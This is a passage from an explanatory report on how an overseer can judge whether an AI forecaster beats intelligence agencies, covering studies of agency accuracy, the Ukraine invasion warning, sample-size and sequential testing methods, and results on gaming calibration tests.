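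Fresher news can explain at most a small part of the market's lead. Traders could use later news because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If that explained the lead, it should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for questions posted within 35 days to 0.017 for those posted after more than 50. When readers took later events into account, the reports' average error fell only from 0.416 to 0.394.

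### Did the study measure the reports or their readers?

Mandel doubts that the readers could put their own opinions aside, because they had just written them down. The reports' wording left room for opinion. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readings differed by 50 percentage points or more.

Across all 258 readings, readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the forecasts they found in the reports. Mandel then averaged the Brier scores for each of the five readers and found a correlation of 0.98 between their scores for their own forecasts and their scores for the reports. The most accurate reader averaged 0.145 and the least accurate 0.362. On this view, Stastny and Lehner had measured the five readers' forecasting skill, and five other readers could have made the same reports look far more or less accurate.

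The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only five data points and the readers answered different sets of questions. A reader who happened to get hard questions would score badly on both measures, even if they had copied every report faithfully.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) made a similar point using a weather example. Suppose someone guesses the average temperature in Toronto for each month of the coming year, then copies the forecasts for those months from a website. The guesses will correlate strongly with the copied forecasts because summer is warmer than winter, even though the copying was unbiased.

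To allow for this, they correlated each reader's interpretation of the reports with the other readers' personal forecasts, which can't have influenced it. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own forecasts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common, which is 6.8% for the other readers' forecasts and 18.5% for the reader's own. So readers' own opinions account for roughly 12% of the variation in how they read the reports. This bias is real but too small to support the claim that the study measured only the readers.

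Lehner and Stastny also deny that each report contains a true probability for readers to recover. Authors who write "fair chance" may have nothing more exact in mind, and policymakers have to interpret the phrase too. If readers' opinions affect how they interpret it, that helps to explain why reports inform people badly. This is a good reply on behalf of an overseer who will only ever see the report, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the report's authors knew more than the market's traders.

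In Mandel's study, the readers' own forecasts before they opened the reports scored 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188. Each reader had worked alone, so the market gained little or nothing from combining many people's forecasts. Mandel also gives a score of 0.150 for the readers' forecasts after reading, which would be better than the market's, but this figure looks doubtful. The standard deviation printed beside it is 0.355, about the largest arithmetically possible with that average, which would mean that nearly every forecast was either 0% or 100%.

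The reports seem to have contained useful knowledge that their forecasts did not reflect. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the one they took the report to imply, and in 32 of those cases their forecast became more accurate. One reader began at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and ended at 25%. Stastny and Lehner think that readers used a report's analysis of causes to reach better conclusions than its authors had. With so few cases, this is only suggestive, but it is a reason for an overseer to ask for an agency's analysis as well as its forecast.

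After this exchange, the evidence supports only a narrow conclusion, that the probabilities experienced colleagues inferred from the agencies' reports were less accurate than the ICPM's prices. It is still unknown whether the analysts who wrote the reports privately had better ones. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the ICPM and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts using the official phrases and others using numbers. This would be simple in principle, but the agencies rarely allow such trials.

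### Scoring an agency from the inside

A Canadian intelligence unit avoided the problem by writing down its probabilities as numbers. Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, gave analysts a list of phrases with fixed values, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The numbers appeared in internal versions of reports, and the division removed them before the reports went to customers, as Mandel explains in Policy Options. Barnes was already tracking outcomes when he met Mandel, and the two turned the exercise into a study.

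Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by the division's 15 analysts from March 2005 to December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgements. Mandel and Barnes removed explanations of past events, conditional forecasts, forecasts without numbers, and about a fifth of those with numbers because their outcomes were unclear. This left 1,514 forecasts. Two experts from outside the division decided what had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases both checked. Managers had reviewed the forecasts and colleagues had often commented on them, so they were much closer to an institution's official judgement than the ICPM's prices were.

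The forecasts were also very accurate, with 94% on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.074, which is the uncertainty (0.240) minus the resolution (0.182) plus the calibration error (0.016). Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The remaining calibration error came mostly from underconfidence. Events the analysts thought likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on hard questions and on questions that mattered to policymakers, perhaps because a mistake there would hurt them most. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes the US training it describes for warning analysts about overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence.

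Mandel and Barnes largely corrected the caution afterwards by raising the odds to the power of 2.2, the same operation as extremizing. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose the power using these same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own records before using it.

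The Good Judgment Project's best poll scored about 0.15 on the doubled scale, which is 0.075 on the scale used here. The Canadian analysts scored almost the same, 0.074, but an overseer can't conclude anything from the match because the questions were different. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts, and some seem easy. One analyst judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. Another forecast, that distrust was "almost certain" to prevent a country and an armed group from becoming closer allies, would resolve "yes" if nothing changed. The unit's questions resolved "yes" and "no" in fairly even proportions, but this was partly because analysts could word a forecast either way, so the even split doesn't mean the questions were hard.

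Leaving out the vague forecasts had a fairly small effect on the average score. When Mandel and Barnes put back the cases with unclear outcomes and gave them partial scores, the average rose to 0.090. Treating forecasts without numbers as 50% gave an average of 0.097.

In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed only in words. They could assign numbers to 2,013, and the other 44% were too imprecise. The usable forecasts again showed very good calibration and resolution, with some underconfidence. Easy questions don't seem to have been the main reason. The reports' most prominent judgements were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts of 5% or less or 95% or more were worse than the others at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Still, nobody outside the agency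 answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether an outsider would have done better.

The Canadian and US results are more consistent than they first appear. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and found that forecasts lost substantial accuracy when readers had to interpret the analysts' words for themselves. This could also explain much of the US reports' poor score. Hard questions may explain some of it too, since an earlier study of unclassified US reports also had readers supply the numbers, yet found far better calibration (an error of 0.018, against 0.097 for the 41 classified reports). An overseer with the authority to do so should ask an agency for its internal probabilities before comparing it with an AI, since the published wording may leave out much of what the agency knows.

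### The warning about Ukraine

Agencies' defenders can point to a case in which secret evidence clearly helped. In early December 2021, the US government warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), a forecasting question dated 10 December, cited a US intelligence report of plans for an invasion by 175,000 troops. According to IFP, US officials called the risk "notable" and later "very high".

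Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were slower. The history on Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) series page shows their combined forecast of an invasion in 2022 rising from 35% on 12 December to 52% on 18 January and 89% on 22 February, just before the invasion.

IFP says Metaculus took until mid-February to pass 50%. The two dates probably refer to different numbers, because Metaculus published both a community median and a weighted forecast that gave more influence to users with good track records. About a week before the invasion, the weighted forecast was 65% and the median was 79%, according to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*. A commenter on *Predicting a global catastrophe* also recalls that the weighted forecast was under 50% when the median was over 50%. The US warnings therefore came about six weeks before the median passed 50% and about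 ten weeks before the weighted forecast did. Favoring users with better records made the forecast worse on this question.

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, told 80,000 Hours (2022) that in January he had thought Russia probably wouldn't invade Ukraine because an invasion didn't make sense. He calls this mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that other people see a situation as you do. An agency that has obtained the invasion plan has much less need to guess whether invading would seem sensible to Vladimir Putin. But a forecaster could judge an invasion likely without secret evidence. Clay Graubard, another forecaster in the same interview, had put the probability at 62% by about 1 January, but lowered it during the month as Russia and the US held talks.

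The public forecasts also depended on the agencies. In February, the signals that Metaculus users were following included President Biden's statement that he was "convinced" Putin had decided to attack. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* records that US intelligence had by then announced that Russian commanders had their orders. Some of the rise on Metaculus therefore came indirectly from secret evidence. Without the warnings, the public forecast might have risen later still. An AI forecaster that reads the news gets the same help, so an overseer shouldn't count its agreement with an agency's public warning as independent confirmation.

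One invasion can't establish whether agencies or public forecasters are better in general. Suppose the US agencies would have said 80% on 12 December, when Metaculus said 35%. The agencies' probability would then have been 80/35, or about 2.3, times the public one. An overseer who had thought the two equally trustworthy on this question should now be about 70% confident in favour of the agencies, which is some evidence but far from decisive. People also remember this case because the warning came true. Someone arguing the other way could cite Iraq, where US agencies with secret sources wrongly concluded before the 2003 war that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

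Even in Ukraine the agencies' record was mixed. The Guardian interviewed more than 100 insiders and found that the CIA and MI6 correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected a swift Russian takeover, while European intelligence services refused to believe the warnings (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2026). Public forecasters also misjudged the fighting. According to IFP, on 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv began, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

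### Where secret files help, and where they mislead

The CIA and MI6 may have done better on the decision to invade than on the course of the war because a decision leaves evidence to steal. Leaders issue orders and planners draw up routes, and a spy or an intercepted message can reveal them. No file in Moscow showed how well Ukraine would fight. Secret evidence should help most when somebody has already made a choice and is hiding it, and least when the outcome depends on what many people will do later. The ACE tournament included questions about oil prices, and an oil price several months ahead is an outcome of the second kind.

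ACE may also have left out many of the questions on which the agencies had the biggest advantage. Volunteers without security clearances had to read every question, so officials presumably couldn't ask any question that would itself reveal a secret.

A large advantage on a few questions would barely change an overall score. Suppose secret files improved the analysts' score from 0.20 to 0.02 on 10 of the 139 questions that Goldstein and colleagues used to compare the amateurs with the ICPM. The average over all 139 would improve by only 0.013. That is slightly less than the standard error of about 0.014 in a similar comparison of two markets a year later, so the improvement could easily be mistaken for chance. Yet those 10 might be the questions a government most needed answered. An AI forecaster could beat an agency on average across a broad set of questions and still be much worse at detecting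 a hidden decision to go to war.

People can also give secret evidence too much credit. In experiments by Travers and colleagues, which Ruhl cites, people treated secrecy as a sign of quality, a rule of thumb psychologists call the secrecy heuristic. The rule has some basis because governments do hide important things, but an intercepted call in which an officer repeats yesterday's newspaper is also secret, and it is no more informative than the newspaper. An overseer could make this mistake by trusting an agency's 30% over an AI's 80% simply because the agency's evidence is classified.

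Distrust can do as much harm. Many European officials dismissed the US and British warnings in the winter of 2021 because, according to NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*, they could not believe a full-scale war was possible in 21st-century Europe.

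## How long must a track record be before it shows skill?

A large lead can show up within about 70 questions, but a small one takes several hundred. These numbers hold only if the questions are unrelated and both sources answer all of them. Few records contain several hundred questions. The ACE tournament took four seasons to resolve about 480, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in four years.

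### Same questions, same day

An overseer should have the AI system and the experts answer the same questions, because scores on different sets of questions can't be compared fairly. The overseer should then subtract one Brier score from the other on each question and average the differences.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed to detect a difference between them. In the Good Judgment Project's experiment with two kinds of prediction market, Atanasov and colleagues report that the market with an automated market maker scored 0.211 and the market without one scored 0.245 on the same 147 questions. Scores on single questions varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.280 and 0.327. If each market had answered a different set of 147 questions, the standard error of the gap would have been about 0.036, slightly more than the gap itself.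 Comparing the markets question by question cut the standard error to about 0.015, which made the gap statistically significant. Without matching, each market would have needed nearly six times as many questions to get the same precision.

The forecasts being compared must also have been made at the same time. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that on questions open for at least 12 weeks, forecasts became steadily more accurate as the resolution date approached. It is therefore unfair to compare an AI's forecast from the eve of an election with an agency's forecast from six months earlier.

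Skipped questions are harder to deal with. In the first tournament season that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, volunteers could answer as many of the 188 questions as they liked, and answered 14 on average. An overseer can restrict the comparison to questions that both sources answered, but if the agency skips whatever it finds difficult, the shared questions will favour it.

### The number of questions

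Let *d* be the true average gap in Brier score between two sources, and *s* the standard deviation of the gap from one question to the next. After *n* unrelated questions, the average gap has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. The usual 5% test declares a difference when the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance will push the observed gap above or below *d*, and 80% of the time it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, *d* must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

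*d* = 2.8 × *s*/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ (2.8 × *s*/*d*)²

With *s* at 0.15, a gap of 0.05 needs about 71 questions and a gap of 0.02 needs about 441.

| True gap *d* | *s* = 0.10 | *s* = 0.15 | *s* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 18 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 71 | 283 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 441 | 1,764 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 1,764 | 7,056 |

Only the ratio of *s* to *d* matters, so the formula works on either Brier scale as long as *s* and *d* use the same one. The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula relies on averages following a bell curve, which they may not do after only eight questions.

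Fairly large forecasting errors can produce small gaps in Brier score. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, another is always 10 percentage points off, and every event has about a 50% chance of happening. On the 0-to-1 scale, *d* is only 0.01 and *s* is 0.10, so an overseer would need 784 questions to tell the two apart. If the second forecaster were 20 points off, 196 questions would be enough.

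The number of questions on which an AI and an agency disagree is more informative than the total number they answer, because identical forecasts get the same score whatever happens. If they answer 400 questions and give identical forecasts on 300 of them, the overseer has about as much evidence of which is better as a 100-question record would give.

The amateurs' market beat the analysts' market, the ICPM, by about 0.02 on 139 questions, which was not significant. By the formula, if *s* was 0.18, as it was for the two amateur markets, detecting a gap of that size would have taken about 635 questions. With 139, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting it, so the lack of significance is weak evidence about whether the lead was real. The 0.08 lead of the project's best poll is much harder to attribute to chance, because 110 questions would have been enough to detect it even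 if *s* was as high as 0.30.

An overseer who has to follow one of the two sources can act on weaker evidence than a 5% test requires. If the true gap is 0.02 and *s* is 0.15, the better source has about an 87% chance of being ahead after 71 questions. It is then sensible to follow the source that is ahead, although its lead does not yet prove that it is better.

### One war is not twenty questions

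The formula assumes that errors on different questions are independent, but real questions are often related. A forecaster who thought in early 2022 that Russia would not invade Ukraine was also likely to be wrong about sanctions, refugees and gas prices. In a US presidential election, a forecaster who trusts polls that overstate one party's support can get several states wrong.

If *n* questions come in equal groups of *m*, and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the record is worth only this many unrelated questions:

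effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

A track record of 100 questions, 20 on each of five wars, is worth about 10 unrelated questions if the correlation *ρ* between questions about the same war is 0.5, and about 21 if it is 0.2. Asking more questions about the same wars soon stops helping, because one war can never count for more than 1/*ρ* questions, which is two if the correlation is 0.5 and five if it is 0.2. A cautious overseer could average the gap between the AI and the experts within each war and treat each average as a single observation, which would leave five observations in this example.

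Daily scores exaggerate the evidence in the same way. Atanasov and colleagues also compared their two markets using the score for every day that each question was open. The standard error fell to 0.002, which made the gap appear to be 13 standard errors from zero, instead of 2.3 with one score per question. Their model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but a market that is behind on a question on Monday will usually still be behind on Tuesday, so the daily scores are not independent. The comparison with one score per question is safer.

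### Rare disasters

Average scores are a poor measure of who can foresee rare disasters. Suppose 200 unrelated questions each ask about a disaster with a 1% chance, and two of the disasters happen. One forecaster says 1% every time. The other says 40% on four questions, including the two that end in disaster, and 1% on the rest. Most governments would much rather have the second forecaster, yet the average scores differ by only 0.005 (0.010 for the first and 0.005 for the second). If both kept performing like this, telling them apart would take about 1,500 questions by the formula, including some 15 disasters.

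The log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would reduce the number of questions needed only to about 1,100. Changing the scoring rule can't make up for having too few disasters in the record. A record of 100 such questions has a 37% chance of containing no disasters, and in that case any false alarms would make the more useful forecaster look worse.

### Do the winners keep winning?

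A good record is partly skill and partly luck. The people at the top of a ranking have usually had more than their share of luck, so their next scores tend to fall back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. The expected size of the fall can be calculated from the correlation between one season's scores and the next. If the correlation is 0.65, someone who was two standard deviations better than average in one season should be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next.

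That was the year-to-year correlation across all the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, according to AI Impacts, which takes the figure from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. AI Impacts also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers and other members of the project wrote that superforecasters did not regress to the mean two years in a row and stayed accurate across hundreds of questions.

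These figures are difficult to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should make the top 2% again. The 70% may reflect a looser standard, since Atanasov and colleagues say that superforecasters kept their title unless they dropped out or asked to leave. The project also moved superforecasters into elite teams as soon as it had picked them, and better teamwork could have hidden a drop in their scores as their luck ran out. To separate the effects of teamwork and luck, the project would have needed a group of top scorers who kept working as before.

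Ordinary forecasters give a cleaner test, because many stayed in the same format from one season to the next. Their rankings correlated between seasons at 0.37 and 0.44 in prediction polls, and at 0.25 and 0.18 in prediction markets. Leaving out the superforecasters probably lowered all four figures. Atanasov and colleagues had expected market rankings to be less stable, because one big bet can decide a trader's earnings for the season. An overseer should therefore put less weight on a trader's profits than on a similar record of Brier scores.

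In the third season, all the superforecasters worked in the same kind of team poll. Those who had spent a year as superforecasters had average scores of about 0.17, while newcomers averaged between 0.19 and 0.20. The newcomers may have been lucky earlier, or the veterans may have learned from a year in elite teams. Either way, overseers should expect a source picked for its good score to do somewhat worse afterward.

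### Track records and credentials

An overseer who has no long track record to judge by might look at other signs of ability. Himmelstein and colleagues compared such signs with track records using the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA ran after ACE. In the 2018 season, 326 volunteers took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before making any forecasts. Their results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variation in accuracy between people.

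The researchers then sorted the questions by the date their answers came in. After every ten answers, they measured each person's past performance and used it to predict accuracy on questions still open. Past performance became a better predictor than the tests after only 20 questions.

"Performance" included how often people forecast as well as how accurate they had been, and for about the first 40 questions the number of forecasts was the better predictor. How often people forecast probably reflected their effort. In the 2019 season, paid recruits all had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session, so effort varied less, and past accuracy was the best predictor as soon as it was available.

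In the first season, people's past accuracy had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.41 with their accuracy on later questions that the researchers had set aside. In the second season, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.55. The correlations for the tests and background information were 0.22 and 0.21. The higher figures for past accuracy came from methods that adjusted for how hard each question was and how early people had answered it.

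Twenty questions can be enough to sort hundreds of people better than a reasoning test does, but they are far too few to show that one source beats another by a small margin. For picking out the top 2% of a large crowd, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months.

Their review also covers signs of expertise that an agency might cite. In Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, those who advised policymakers and spoke to the media more often were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. How relevant experts rated their own expertise had almost no relation to their calibration. In another study, physicians who had worked on a clinical trial were no better at predicting its result than outside observers. None of these studies tested an intelligence agency, but they are a reason not to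 accept prestige or inside access in place of a track record.

### Checking the score as it comes in

Most overseers will probably check the running score and stop when one source seems clearly ahead, rather than fix the number of questions at 441 in advance and look only at the end. This makes an ordinary 5% test unreliable, because each check is another opportunity for a gap to appear by chance. If two sources are equally good, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of ten evenly spaced checks will show a "significant" difference. With 100 checks, the chance is about 37%.

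A betting scheme avoids the problem. The overseer starts with one imaginary dollar, chooses a stake between 0 and 1, and after each question multiplies the money by

1 + stake × (agency's Brier score − AI's Brier score)

The bet makes money when the AI scores better than the agency. In the example where the AI forecasts 80% and the agency forecasts 30%, a stake of 0.5 turns $1 into about $1.23 if the attack happens and $0.73 if it doesn't. If the AI is no better than the agency, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how often the overseer checks or how long the record becomes. To also test whether the agency is better, the overseer can run a second bet on the agency and wait for either bet to reach $40.

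In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), Choe and Ramdas develop more refined tests of this kind and a running margin of error that stays valid at every check. Their method estimates the average gap so far, so it allows for sources that get better or worse over time. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to several forecasters at once and applies it to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

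This freedom usually requires a somewhat longer record. With *s* at 0.15 and a stake of 0.87, a bet on the better source would typically reach $40 after roughly 110 questions if the true gap is 0.05, compared with 71 for the fixed-length test. If the gap is 0.02, it would take roughly 420. A badly chosen stake can make the required record much longer. With a stake of 0.2, detecting the 0.02 gap would take over 1,000 questions.

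The simple version also assumes that each question is settled before the next bet begins, but geopolitical questions usually overlap. If one ceasefire settles five of them, the overseer should combine the five into a single bet.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who only wants to look accurate can do well on tests of calibration. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can make rain forecasts that will almost certainly become well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

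Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent called Nature. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, and Nature decides whether it rains. The forecaster can see all the past weather and can choose today's forecast at random. Nature may know the forecaster's method but not the result of today's random draw.

The randomness is essential. If the forecasts were predictable, an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise.

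Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical Calibration*, simplifies a later proof by Foster, which works roughly like this:

1. Divide the probabilities into brackets, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bracket, keep a running total of how far the rain has exceeded the top of the bracket or fallen short of the bottom.
2. If some bracket has neither an excess nor a shortfall, forecast a number in that bracket.
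3. Otherwise, the lowest bracket must have had too much rain, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the highest must have had too little. Somewhere in between are two neighbouring brackets, the lower with too much rain and the upper with too little.
4. Choose between those two at random. If the 30–40% bracket has an excess of 6 and the 40–50% bracket a shortfall of 3, choose the lower one a third of the time and the upper one two thirds of the time.

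If it rains, the forecaster either adds to the lower bracket's excess or reduces the upper bracket's shortfall. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. Whether or not it rains, the odds in step 4 make the expected harm and benefit, measured by the squares of the totals, cancel. The totals therefore grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of days, so the error per day shrinks towards zero.

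Nothing in this method involves studying the weather. Good calibration on its own is therefore weak evidence that a secretive source knows anything.

Sandroni, and later Olszewski and Sandroni, showed that many other tests have the same weakness. As *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* summarises this research, if a test can be passed by an expert who knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly, a strategic forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. The main version of the result makes four assumptions:

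- the overseer tests one expert alone, using only the forecasts and the outcomes
- the test ends after a finite number of questions
- an expert who knows the true probabilities is almost sure to pass, whatever those probabilities are
- the forecaster knows the test and can randomise

The proof again uses a game against Nature. Suppose the test passes honest experts at least 95% of the time. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass with at least a 95% chance. Under the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, going second in a game like this is no advantage when both players can randomise. So some random mix of forecasts must give the ignorant forecaster at least a 95% chance of passing without seeing Nature's probabilities. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find that mix, so cheating on a complicated test may be much harder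 than cheating on calibration.

Relaxing the assumptions can make testing useful again. Stewart shows that effective tests generally exist if the overseer starts with beliefs about which probabilities are plausible and accepts a small chance of failing a real expert. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) limits the expert to theories that someone could learn from data, and requires the expert to name a date by which the data will support a sharp prediction about future frequencies. The resulting test passes an expert who knows the true process and can't be cheated by one who doesn't.

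### Why a second forecaster helps

Choosing between an AI and an agency is easier for an overseer than testing one expert alone. Suppose that each day Nature secretly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. No fair test could fail that forecaster alone, because the coins might have been ordinary ones. A second forecaster who can see which coin Nature picked, and says 90% or 10% to match, will score 0.09. By the sample-size formula, 18 tosses are enough to tell the two forecasters apart.

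Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) explain in *Comparative Testing of Experts* why the impossibility result fails here. Its proof relies on the fact that, with one expert, a random choice between coins is equivalent to a single coin with averaged odds. This equivalence no longer holds once another expert knows which coin was chosen.

An ignorant forecaster will find it hard to win if sources are compared on the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. If the true chance of an event is 80% and the ignorant forecaster says 50%, the ratio of its forecast to the true probability is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when the event happens and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when it doesn't. Weighted by the true chances, these ratios average exactly 1, as they would for any other forecast. The product of the ratios over many questions therefore also averages 1, so the ignorant forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever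 being ahead by 20 to 1, even if it randomises its forecasts.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration, which checks each expert's calibration separately for each forecast the other expert made. An overseer could collect 20 unrelated questions on which the AI said 80% and the agency said 30%. About 16 of the events should happen if the AI is right, and about 6 if the agency is. If the overseer favours the AI when 12 or more happen and the agency when fewer do, chance would lead them to the wrong source only about 1% of the time. If 11 happen, though, neither source is well calibrated on these questions.

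Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do. False experts fail except under a set of true probabilities that is small in a topological sense, though not necessarily unlikely in practice. The test also needs a lot of data. Ten brackets for each source make 100 combinations, so a record of several hundred questions would leave only a few in each. An overseer would have to use broad bands such as low, medium and high.

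These guarantees are strongest when one source knows the true probabilities, but neither an AI nor an agency will know them exactly. *On comparison of expert* (2017) describes the overseer's task as deciding which forecaster is better informed. If both are poor, the comparison will still produce a winner, but that forecaster may not be worth following. Adding a third forecaster that always predicts the base rate would help the overseer notice this.

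## How far should an announced win be discounted?

An overseer often has no matched record to study, only an announcement that an AI system has beaten the experts. How much to believe it depends mainly on how often such claims turn out to be true and how many failed attempts went unreported. Suppose the overseer gives a claim a 10% chance of being true before seeing any results. A significant win in a single fair test raises that to about 64%, but a win that is the best of twenty independent attempts raises it only to about 12%.

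"Base rate" can mean two things here. The event base rate is how often the events in the questions happen, and an overseer needs it to tell whether a score is impressive. The claim base rate is how often claims to beat experts turn out to be true, and the 10% above is one guess at it.

### Good scores that take no skill

The US Supreme Court reverses about 70% of the decisions it reviews, and in its 2008 term it reversed about 80%. Someone who knew nothing about the cases could therefore have been right about 80% of the time that term by always predicting a reversal. When citing these figures, technicalities and colleagues say they could not tell whether players of FantasySCOTUS, a game of predicting the court's decisions, had done any better than that.

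High accuracy is even easier to reach when the event being predicted is rare. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives the example of a screening test for mild cognitive impairment that detects 80% of the people who have the condition and clears 95% of those who don't. Because only about 1% of the population has the condition, the test is right for 94.9% of people, but a doctor who told everyone they didn't have it would be right for 99%.

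A skill score corrects for this by measuring a forecaster against a simple baseline, usually someone who states the event base rate every time:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that match the baseline, and negative for anything worse. If half the events happen, the baseline's Brier score is 0.25, so a Brier score of 0.12 gives a skill score of 0.52. If 80% happen, the baseline scores 0.16, and the same 0.12 gives a skill score of 0.25. If 5% happen, the skill score is −1.53.

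The US intelligence forecasts that Stastny and Lehner studied look poor on this measure. Relative to the event base rate in each study, the skill score is −0.26 for the analysts' market and −0.69 for the readings of the agencies' reports, compared with 0.69 for the Canadian analysts.

These baselines are a little hard on the forecasters, because nobody knew in advance what share of the events would happen. But the Canadian baseline may be too easy to beat, because the analysts could word a forecast either way, which pushed the baseline's score towards its worst possible value. Someone who always predicted no change might have done far better on the same questions. When a developer announces a high skill score, the overseer should ask what the baseline was.

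### Which past claims are similar?

Simple statistical rules have the best record against experts. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies available in 1954 comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, and concluded that the evidence strongly favoured the formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) covered 136 comparisons and found that the formula almost always matched or beat the human judge. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) put the average advantage at about 10%. The formulas won by a substantial margin in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

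An overseer who saw AI forecasters as the latest statistical rules might therefore start at about 40%. That is probably too generous when the experts have secret evidence, because this research compared two ways of combining the same data, whereas an agency with an informant in the defence ministry has data that the AI lacks. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, reviewed more than 280 publications and concluded that neither people nor quantitative methods are better everywhere. Which does better depends partly on the amount, quality and form of the data.

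There is much less evidence on how skilled generalists compare with specialists. When technicalities and colleagues looked for studies in 2022, they found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In others, the experts had goals besides accuracy, or there were too few of them to make a good group forecast. Only one study, an unpublished extension of a disease-forecasting study by Sell and others, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters did about 3% better. If the experts' Brier score was 0.20, that is a gap of 0.006. Detecting a gap that small would take about 4,900 questions if *s* (the standard deviation of the gap from question to question) were 0.15. A later tournament on existential risk also included both superforecasters and specialists, but many of its questions won't resolve for decades.

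Who wins can also depend on the measure of accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work in 15 versions of an online task, each with a different kind of motivation. They also asked students and online workers. Individual experts missed the true figures by 8% on average. Undergraduates did somewhat worse, MBA students significantly worse and online workers much worse. But all these groups did as well as the experts when scored only on how well they ranked the 15 versions. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, against 0.83 for the experts' average.

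Before the experiment, DellaVigna and Pope named three measures of accuracy, and they openly acknowledge that rank order was not one of them. A less careful team could have reported only the ranking and announced that online workers beat economists.

They also found that selecting people by their results works, as it did in the Good Judgment Project. The top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, selected by measures such as their accuracy on other predictions, beat the typical expert by 15% on predictions not used to select them. This again compares selected amateurs with unselected experts. Selecting experts the same way also improved their results, but by less.

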